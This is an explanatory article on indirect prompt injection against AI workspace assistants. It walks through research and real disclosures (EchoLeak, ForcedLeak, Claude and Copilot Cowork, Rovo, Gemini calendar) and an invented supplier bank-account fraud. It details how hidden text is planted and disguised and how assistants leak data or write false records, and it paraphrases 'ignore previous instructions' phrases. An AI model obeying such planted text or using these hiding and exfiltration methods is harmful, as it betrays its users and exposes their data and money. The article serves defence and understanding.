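# Prompt injection in AI assistants that read workspace data and prepare writes for approval

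## What is a workspace assistant, and what is prompt injection?

A workspace assistant is an AI system that reads a person's or a firm's email, files, calendar and business records, and can change them by calling other programs. Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next). The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them. An assistant with access to a mailbox reads text from anyone who knows the address, so an attacker needs neither a password nor contact with its user.

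Vendors acknowledge the problem. Microsoft warns personal-account users of the Copilot Cowork preview that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions", and asks them to check results closely in tasks involving payments, personal information, messages to others, or changes to accounts and files. According to Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the most common and simplest safeguard is for the assistant to ask a person for approval before taking an action with outside consequences. How well this safeguard works depends on how a harmful proposal comes about and what the person can see of its history when deciding.

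### The working loop

Suppose an accounts clerk asks a workspace assistant to update the supplier records from this week's email. The assistant's software places the request after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and adds a description of the tools the model may use. Together, these make up the model's context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output.

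The model relies on ordinary software to access a mailbox. It outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "find messages received since Monday", and the software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then processes the longer context and outputs another call, perhaps to open one of the messages or look up a supplier in the accounts database. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), similarly describes an agent as software that repeatedly processes a model's output to perform a task and supplies the results to the model as further context.

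After a dozen rounds, the context contains one sentence from the clerk and several pages written by other people, including suppliers, couriers, colleagues, the writer of a newsletter and whoever last filled in the contact form on the firm's website. Any text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written is untrusted content, even when most of it is honest. The model receives this content in the same sequence of text as the clerk's request. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The reasons a model follows instructions in the data lie in how models work and how developers train them.

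A tool call that reads brings information into the assistant's context and leaves the firm's records unchanged. A tool call that writes changes something outside the context, such as by sending a message, editing a record, sharing a file or adding a meeting to someone's calendar. An assistant may execute a write immediately or stage it. When it stages a write, it prepares the change in full, and the system holds the change unexecuted until a person, called the approver, accepts or rejects it.

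Copilot Cowork works in this second way for actions that Microsoft regards as sensitive. The user describes a task and can watch Cowork carry it out step by step, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product says that Cowork shows a dialog with a preview of the content before it sends an email, posts in the Teams chat program or schedules a meeting. The user can approve the action, cancel it, or choose to skip future prompts for similar actions. Here the person who set the task is also the approver. A firm can instead give the decision to somebody else, as it would with a large payment, but that approver starts out knowing less about the task than the person who set it.

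### Direct and indirect injection

The attack got its name in 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He asked it to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage was an order to ignore the directions above and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!". GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning before the passage that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. The output did not change. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term four months before he did.

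Goodside's experiment is a case of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the system. The target is usually whoever built the system. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and members of the public promptly took control of it. Willison reports that one of them got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

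In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who places instructions in an email, document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. NIST notes that the victim is often the system's own user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example from recruitment. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

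Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their test system, which was close to a workspace assistant, connected OpenAI models, including GPT-4, to tools that could search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look through an address book and keep notes between sessions. In one demonstration, an incoming email contained instructions that made the assistant read the address book and forward the same message to the contacts in it, where other people's assistants might read it. In another, the model saved part of the attack to its notes, and the attacker regained control when a later session read them. The researchers also attacked Bing Chat, then a new Microsoft product, and found that it acted on prompts planted in a web page that it would have refused if a user had typed them in the chat window.

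These demonstrations showed that the attack is possible, but the researchers did not measure how often it would succeed against an assistant in ordinary use. The email tools in the test system delivered content that the researchers had prepared, and the models are long out of date. The paper's description of the attack still applies to any system that lets a model read other people's text and then act.

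Indirect injection is different from jailbreaking, though the two are easy to confuse. Jailbreaking means trying to get a model past restrictions on its output, for instance to make it explain something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker can combine the two, but an injection against a workspace assistant often doesn't need a jailbreak, since changing a supplier's details or emailing a file to an auditor is ordinary office work. Even a model that is excellent at judging dangerous requests might see nothing to refuse, because the request is harmful only in that it comes from an attacker instead of the user.

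### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing information was in the same directory.

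One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy found no faulty line of code. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the customer's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a capability the customer had handed over, and the customer would have had none for the billing file.

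A workspace assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It can edit supplier records because the clerk can. Someone who emails the firm has no such right, but if the assistant acts on the email's text, the accounts system receives a valid request from an authorised program and carries it out. David C thinks the assistant's case is worse. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he argues, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. He still recommends using ordinary code around the model to limit what the whole system can do. Hossain and colleagues list agent software that borrows Hardy's capabilities among the existing defences.

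### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here can send an email to an address that the assistant reads, share a file with an employee, or fill in a form whose entries end up in the firm's records. They have no account on the firm's systems, and they cannot change the user's request or the software, including the model, tools, permissions and approval step. NIST calls the power to supply content in this way "resource control" and distinguishes it from the power to query a model, tamper with its training data or modify the model itself. Hossain and colleagues make nearly the same distinction.

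This leaves out dishonest employees and thieves with stolen passwords, who can often do their damage without an assistant. The attacker may still know how the assistant behaves. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their text, and that their failed tool calls could expose them to a firm that keeps good logs. But an attacker who subscribes to the same product can practise on their own mailbox, where the victim sees nothing. The attacker also doesn't always have to wait for a suitable request. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user. An assistant that sorts mail as it arrives would be an obvious target for such an attack.

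Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect happens, so a harmful proposal that nobody executes is a failure. When a system holds writes for approval, the attacker must therefore get the assistant to propose a harmful write and the approver to accept it.

### What the attacker wants

Often the attacker wants data, such as a customer list, a contract, or other people's emails. The most obvious way to get it out is through a write. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals, but an instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to put the raw invoice rows in the file instead. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that reading can also leak data. When an assistant fetches a web page, the address it requests can contain information, and whoever runs the server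 receives it.

A planted prompt can also make the assistant draw private information out of the user. In one of Greshake's test sessions, the prompt told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not explain how. The model asked about the user's plans for the next day, then about their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their own name. Later it offered a link that ended with the name spelled roughly backwards.

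An attacker may also try to create a false record, such as a changed delivery address or a new contact for a customer. The damage can come weeks later, when somebody relies on the entry. An attacker who wants money may try to make the assistant transfer it, if the assistant can make transfers, or use a false record to misdirect a payment the firm already planned to make.

An attack can make the assistant give a misleading summary without any write. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results, and they describe attacks that would hide particular emails from a personal assistant's user. Requiring approval for writes offers no direct protection against such attacks, and a false summary might even persuade an approver to accept some other change. NIST also lists attacks on availability, such as an instruction to do a time-consuming task before answering. These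 waste the firm's time without needing a harmful write.

### The supplier's bank account

An invented attack on the clerk's request illustrates the problem. The week's email contains sixty messages, including one with a stationery supplier's new telephone number and one about a haulage firm's move. A third looks like a courier's delivery notice, but below the notice is a paragraph addressed to any AI system that processes the mailbox. It instructs the system to replace a packaging supplier's bank account number with another as part of its update of supplier records. The new account belongs to the attacker, and the packaging supplier knows nothing about the message.

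The assistant searches the mailbox and opens the messages, and the paragraph enters its context along with everything else. If the model follows it, the resulting tool call specifies a supplier, a field and a new value, just as the others do. The system stages three writes, for the telephone number, the address and the bank account. They must be approved by a finance manager who did not give the task and has not read the sixty emails.

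Fraudsters have long sent firms false bank details in a supplier's name, and a human clerk can fall for that too. With a planted instruction, the sender does not have to pose as the supplier or write anything a person would believe. A clerk who read the courier's notice would find it very odd that it mentioned a packaging supplier's bank account. But a manager reviewing the proposed change to the supplier's record may have no sign that a courier's notice prompted it. If the manager accepts the change, no money moves until the supplier's next invoice falls due, when the firm's own payment run sends the money to the attacker.

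## Why does a language model obey instructions it finds in data?

The courier's notice and the clerk's request reach the model in the same form because software splits the context into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats this until it has produced a tool call or an answer.

The sequence does contain some information about where text came from, because the assistant's software puts special tokens, called role tags, around each stretch of text to mark it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the tags grew out of a formatting trick. An early language model given the question "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?" instead of answering,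 so people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that only the software can insert.

A role tag is an input like any other token, and it affects the output only as far as the model has learned to use it in training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two ways the model learns this. Providers deliberately train models to put the system prompt and the user above tool output. Ordinary training data has a similar effect, because much of it consists of recorded conversations in which the model almost always follows the system prompt. A privileged tag therefore gives text more influence, but it is one of several learned signals, and the model may weigh it wrongly when the wording of an email conflicts with it.

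### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, can be prevented with parameterised queries. Suppose a website lets staff search for a customer, and its program builds the database command by joining its own text to whatever someone types in the search box. An attacker can type a name, a quotation mark that ends the name early, and then their own command, which the database runs. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a gap for the name and sends the typed text separately, as the value for that gap. The database then treats all of the typed text as a name to search for, whatever it contains.

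Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues. A programmer can keep the instructions a database executes apart from the data it stores or compares. A language model processes all its text in the same way, and in his words "there is only ever 'next token'". He sees detecting injections, training models to favour instructions over data, and marking the data for the model as attempts to add this separation to a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

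His argument explains why a developer can't offer the kind of guarantee a database gives, but it leaves open how much protection training can provide without one. A model could in principle learn to weigh role tags so heavily that the wording of an email hardly mattered. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have learned to do this.

### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues studied this question in four open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. At each layer, a model computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates which role the token belongs to.

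Ordinary conversations would have been poor training material for the probe. Text with a user tag normally also reads like something a user would write, so the probe could have learned the style and ignored the tag. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of five roles in turn. Since the words stayed the same, the probe could succeed only by detecting what the tags did to the hidden state. They then defined the "Userness" of a token t, with hidden state h_t, as the probability that the probe gives to the user role:

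Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Next they wrapped 200 conversations in tool tags, as if the text had arrived in a web page or an email, and applied the probe to the parts that users had written. These parts averaged 76% to 88% Userness, depending on the model, compared with 84% to almost 100% with the correct tags. The probability of the tool role stayed below 20%. The tags made some difference, but the probe responded mostly to style, even though it had learned only from tags. This suggests that the models represent text that has a user tag and text that sounds like a user in much the same way.

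To find out whether this matters for attacks, the researchers wrote a single command to find a file of credentials and upload it to an outside server. They put the command into 212 templates that varied only the text around it. Seventy-three stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 imitated the message headers of other models, 67 made small changes to such headers, and 30 gave no sign of a role. In each of 1,000 attempts, the researchers picked a template and one of ten Wikipedia articles at random, hid the command in the article using the template, and asked an agent to summarise the page. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

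The researchers measured Userness only on the command's tokens, not the template's. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest Userness group and 70% in the highest. An attacker who couldn't alter the tool tag could still raise the command's Userness by falsely stating that the user had written it.

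Templates that name the user might be better attacks for some unrelated reason. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that takes account of the role each template declared:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template declares the user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

If two templates declare the same role, the one whose Userness is ten percentage points higher has about 1.8 times the odds of success. The declared role also has its own effect, so Userness doesn't capture everything that makes a template work.

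This is a strong correlation in one model, and it doesn't prove that the hidden state causes the agent to obey. The researchers varied the text, which can change a model's behaviour in ways the probe does not measure, and did not alter the hidden state directly. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. They wrote arguments for granting a harmful request, imitating the style of the private reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and put these arguments in the user's message. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose. Absurd arguments in the reasoning style worked almost as well as plausible ones.

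Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks, without reliably identifying where text comes from. Their evidence for this is weaker. The model in the 1,000 attempts was by far the most susceptible of those they attacked. In a separate test, an ordinary planted command succeeded against it 26% of the time and against the others no more than 2%. They did not probe any model with more than about 120 billion parameters, so the relationship between Userness and success could differ in the largest commercial models.

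### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give more weight to an instruction's source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, which ranks the system prompt highest, the user's message below it and tool output lowest. In this method, a lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones and "misaligned" if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones.

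To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. To teach it to ignore misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. For web browsing, they also trained a second model to mislead the first by planting instructions in search results.

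The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. After training, it resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and it also resisted planted instructions from tools that the training had left out. But it sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, applied the method to a newer model in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that revised its messages according to whether they worked. They then paid 127 people to try to make the original and trained models break higher-ranked rules, with a bounty for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one. The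 tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, and most did not resemble office work. Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), for instance, generates them from pairs of text-processing instructions.

The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is a real gain, but it doesn't create a boundary. Training makes it harder to find wording that defeats the ranking, but can't rule out that such wording exists. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily. A parameterised query avoids this problem because it works without anyone anticipating what an attacker will type.

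Ye and colleagues point out that more suspicion also has a drawback, because a model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files may distrust them even when they come from its user.

### Instructions the user wants followed

Even a perfect ranking would leave a harder problem. Guo and colleagues state their ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible response and works down from the system prompt. At each rank, the model keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless this would leave none, in which case it ignores the rank. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C the set that satisfies the instructions at rank i, then:

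B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if this set is not empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise

The clerk asked the assistant to update the supplier records from the week's email. Changing the packaging supplier's bank account is one way to update a supplier record, so the planted instruction is compatible with the request. Under a literal reading of the procedure, the assistant should follow it, because the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions and the planted instruction doesn't conflict with any other.

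Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools. This rule suits tasks such as summarising or translating an email, which never require the assistant to do what the email asks. But people also tell an assistant to do what a support ticket asks, or to work through a list colleagues have filled in. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be far less useful, and listed their rule as something to refine.

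*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a rule can reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. It contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. With no defence and no attack, an agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 53% of the tasks. Two filters that screen out suspected injections reduced this to 0% and 10%, because they also removed instructions the agent needed. Another filter left the agent's normal work intact but let 27% of attacks succeed, compared with 38% without a filter.

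A better filter might make fewer of these mistakes, but it could not decide every case from the words alone. Li and colleagues note that the same instruction may deserve trust in a website's official controls but not in a customer review. The right decision also depends on what the user asked for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to the content. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address to enter. In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". In an "action-open" task, such as doing everything on a to-do list, the content determines the action too.

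Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap. Both models are old, so these success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the reason for the gap doesn't depend on a particular model. An attacker who can write to a to-do list can add an item in the same form as the others. The item doesn't need to imitate the user or look like a command to an AI system. This limits what role confusion can explain. A model that correctly identified the source of every token might still carry out the planted item because its user asked it to do what was on the list.

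To tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one, the assistant needs to know what the user meant to delegate. If the haulage firm emails "please use our new address from Monday", the clerk wants the assistant to act on it. The clerk presumably did not mean to let a courier change another company's bank details. But the clerk's request does not rule this out, and the clerk may never have considered whether an email should be enough to change any supplier's bank details.

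The assistant could ask the clerk for clarification. But Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sehwag and colleagues in which agents became much more susceptible to injection while seeking clarification. The clerk could also specify every supplier, field and new value in advance, but would have to read the sixty emails first.

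## How does planted text reach the assistant and become an action?

The courier's notice would reach the clerk's assistant by a route that researchers have tested on several commercial products. An attacker places text where the assistant can read it, usually hides it from people, and waits for a user's ordinary request to bring it into the assistant's context. If the attack works, the assistant also does something the user never asked for.

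### Placing and hiding the text

Email is the easiest way for an attacker to get text to the assistant. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs security researchers discovered in January 2025, began with a single email, which the attacker could send from any address. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Strangers can also send calendar invitations and sales enquiries. Salesforce's customer-records software offers a web form that saves each enquiry as a record. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) says the form's description field holds about 42,000 characters, enough for more than a dozen pages.

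Sometimes the victim gives the assistant the planted text. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a January 2026 report from the security firm PromptArmor, describes a user who finds a document online and uploads it to the assistant. The document poses as a "skill", a file that tells an assistant how to do a certain kind of task. A skill suits an attacker because the user wants the assistant to follow its instructions.

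Attackers can hide text because a person sees only what a program displays, while the assistant may receive the underlying code. Daniel Rapp of the security firm Proofpoint notes in IEEE Spectrum that the recipient of an email does not see everything in it, which can include headers, plain text and HTML (the code that formats web pages). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email security, often finds four hiding methods. Attackers put instructions in HTML comments, which mail programs do not show, or style the text to be invisible. They also encode it in Base64, as a string of letters and digits that few people can read but a model may decode, and use zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* describes a related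 method, in which attackers write whole messages using a little-used block of characters that contains an invisible counterpart of each ordinary letter.

PromptArmor used a simpler method, planting the instructions in a Word file in white one-point type on a white background, with almost no line spacing.

Other attackers leave the text visible and disguise its purpose. Aim Labs wrote the EchoLeak email as instructions for the employee who received it, without mentioning AI. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to stop injections before they reached Copilot's model, but it let the email through. Software that strips invisible characters from a message won't remove a visible sentence that resembles a colleague's request.

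### From the mailbox into the plan

The clerk asked about the whole week's email, so the assistant would open the courier's notice regardless of its subject. For a narrower question, an assistant has to choose what to read. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the firm's content for passages related to the question and adds them to the context. A common method converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This method would retrieve a short planted email only when someone asked about its subject.

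Ravia's team got round this by sending one long email. They titled each section as a guide to a different personnel topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the attack in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

The team also considered a subtler method, in which an attacker makes random changes to the spelling of a passage. They compared the embeddings before and after such changes, using cosine similarity:

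cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With one OpenAI embedding model, altering the text lowered the similarity to as little as 0.7, which was less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The team expected a language model would still understand the altered text. An attacker might therefore alter many copies of one instruction so that they match a wide range of possible questions. But the team did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, so they could not choose the right alterations and relied on the headings instead.

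An attacker who uses a calendar may not need any of this. In January 2026, Miggo Security reported an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that began with a calendar invitation. Nothing happened until the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then read all the calendar events, including the planted one, to find the answer, as Android Authority explains. Lionel Dartnall of Check Point, interviewed in *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI* (Mashabane, 2026), describes this as "parking" an instruction until the assistant finds it during an unrelated task.

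Once the planted text is in the context, the model may follow it. In these demonstrations, the attack usually leaves the user's task in place and adds a step. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who asked Copilot Cowork for a recap of the week's work. A skill the user had uploaded contained a false claim that a service could create document previews for the recap. To use it, the assistant had to collect download links for the user's files and pass them to an outside website. This gave the assistant a reason to treat the theft as part of writing the recap, and the attack took up five lines of an 81-line file.

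Ravia thinks the clearest sign of an attack is the data that the new step uses. An email from outside a firm should not be able to direct an assistant to the firm's confidential files. When one does, he calls it an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions using a more privileged one to reach protected data, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler. His team also added a line to the EchoLeak email that told Copilot not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot's answer did not cite it.

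### Leaks while the assistant only reads

As Greshake and colleagues pointed out, the address of a web page or image can carry data to whoever runs the server.

EchoLeak used an image to send data to the attacker. When the user asked a question, Copilot's answer included an image address on the attacker's server, with the most sensitive information from the context added to the address. The user's browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also blocked images from domains Microsoft had not approved, but one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the attacker could route the data through Microsoft's server.

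The attack did not have to pass an approval step. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own, and here it only had to answer a question. According to their timeline, Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

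Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, which works across Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (documents), could leak data by opening a web address itself. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (5 August 2026), a user uploads a guide with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches both systems, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's website, and opens it. It then suggests ticket updates as if nothing else had happened. PromptArmor notes that the hidden instructions could also come from a support ticket.

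Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. An administrator could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but Rovo could still open addresses, and the attack still worked. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and received a case number, but says Atlassian did not reply to its later messages. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. Atlassian had fixed a different Rovo flaw in July that let an attacker put instructions in a link, but neither report establishes whether that fix affected uploaded files. The Hacker News objects to PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click" because the user has to give Rovo the file and make a request.

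In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the attacker put instructions in the description field of a web enquiry form, and Salesforce stored them with the rest of the enquiry. According to Information Security Buzz, the instructions took effect when an employee later asked Agentforce about that enquiry, and they could make Agentforce send customer data to an outside address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* notes that Agentforce agents can carry out tasks without human oversight, so a firm relied on technical controls to stop the data from leaving. One weak point was an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Noma Security reported the attack to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce secured the domain again and blocked agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

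### Writes that carry the data out

Miggo's attack on Gemini leaked data through an ordinary calendar entry. The planted invitation directed Gemini to summarise the user's meetings for a given day and put the summary in the description of a new event. Gemini created the event and answered the user's question by saying that the time slot was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read about the private meetings. The Hacker News reports that the user did not have to take any action for this to happen, so Gemini created the event without approval. According to Dataconomy (2026), the attack bypassed a separate model that Google used to detect malicious prompts. Google has since fixed the flaw.

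The security firm Praetorian concludes from a similar demonstration that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to can become a way out for data. A company that blocks outside web addresses could still lose data through a comment on a shared document.

In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, the victim had connected Cowork to a folder of property documents and asked it to analyse them using the uploaded skill. The hidden text led Cowork to run a command that uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked for approval. Cowork runs such commands on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only a short list of web domains. Willison (2026) explains that the list included Anthropic's own domain. The planted text supplied the attacker's access key for it.

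PromptArmor published this on 14 January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. After the new report, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

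Microsoft's Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that messages to the user who gave the task went out without approval, and the user could not change this. In the weekly recap test, the assistant therefore sent its user a Teams message containing external images. The image addresses contained download links that gave anyone who had them access to the user's files, and the attacker received these links when the user opened the message. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's runs. PromptArmor presented the exception as a risk of the product's design and advised administrators to restrict employees' access and file downloads. It had also told Microsoft about a separate flaw that let data out of Copilot Cowork directly.

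An approval step can also come too late. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of another PromptArmor report, describes an attack through a CV that a recruiter uploads to Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. The assistant updates a hiring tracker and inserts an image whose address contains the tracker's text. Notion asks the user whether to trust the address, but by then it has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image, so the tracker's text is sent even if the user rejects the change.

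### False summaries that lead a person to act

An attacker can use an assistant's summary to get a person to make a write. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text that told an assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might make the change and later pay the attacker.

This would work on an assistant with no permission to edit anything. In the supplier example, the finance manager would have no staged write to review, because the clerk would have typed in the new account number. The only obstacle would be whatever check the firm applies to changes its own staff make. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and supplier changes, which would cover this case only if the rule also applied to employees. Mascellino's account of the email does not identify the assistant, include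 a vendor's response, or establish whether any employee acted on the false task.

In an earlier case, from July 2025, text in a zero-size font caused Gemini's email summary to include a false security alert, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*. There was no write to approve here either. In an advisory on the flaw, SmarterMSP suggested teaching staff to verify security warnings from any source through official channels. That may be hard to teach. Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI*, says people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistants.

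### Lasting changes to records and memory

Researchers have published much less about attacks that leave false information behind. The closest case to the supplier's bank account is a June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks, which Willison (2025) summarises. It targeted an Atlassian server that lets AI assistants work with Atlassian's products. An outsider submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee who doesn't know about the instructions uses an assistant on the ticket, the assistant carries them out with the employee's permissions, and can copy internal data into the ticket or alter data in the firm's system.

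The attack on Gemini also belongs partly in this group. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, listed deceptive calendar events among its results, and a false meeting can mislead people even if it contains no stolen data.

An assistant's memory can also preserve an attack, as the saved notes in Greshake's test system did. In 2025, Barracuda warned in general terms of emails that try to corrupt an assistant's memory or the data it retrieves, in a text that IDM's *Threat Spotlight* republished. An attack can persist more simply in Copilot Cowork, which automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's online storage, so a planted skill stays in use until somebody removes it. If the user schedules the weekly recap to run by itself, the attack can run every week with nobody watching.

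The shortage of cases may have more to do with how researchers work than with what attackers can do. A researcher can prove a leak by showing stolen text in a server log. A false bank account number does no visible harm until a company pays an invoice to that account, and a researcher can't let that happen to a real company.

### Attacks seen in use

All of these cases except Barracuda's invoice email are demonstrations by researchers, usually on accounts and data they had set up. The Hacker News notes that neither report on Rovo mentions an attack on a real organisation, but adds that this does not mean there were none.

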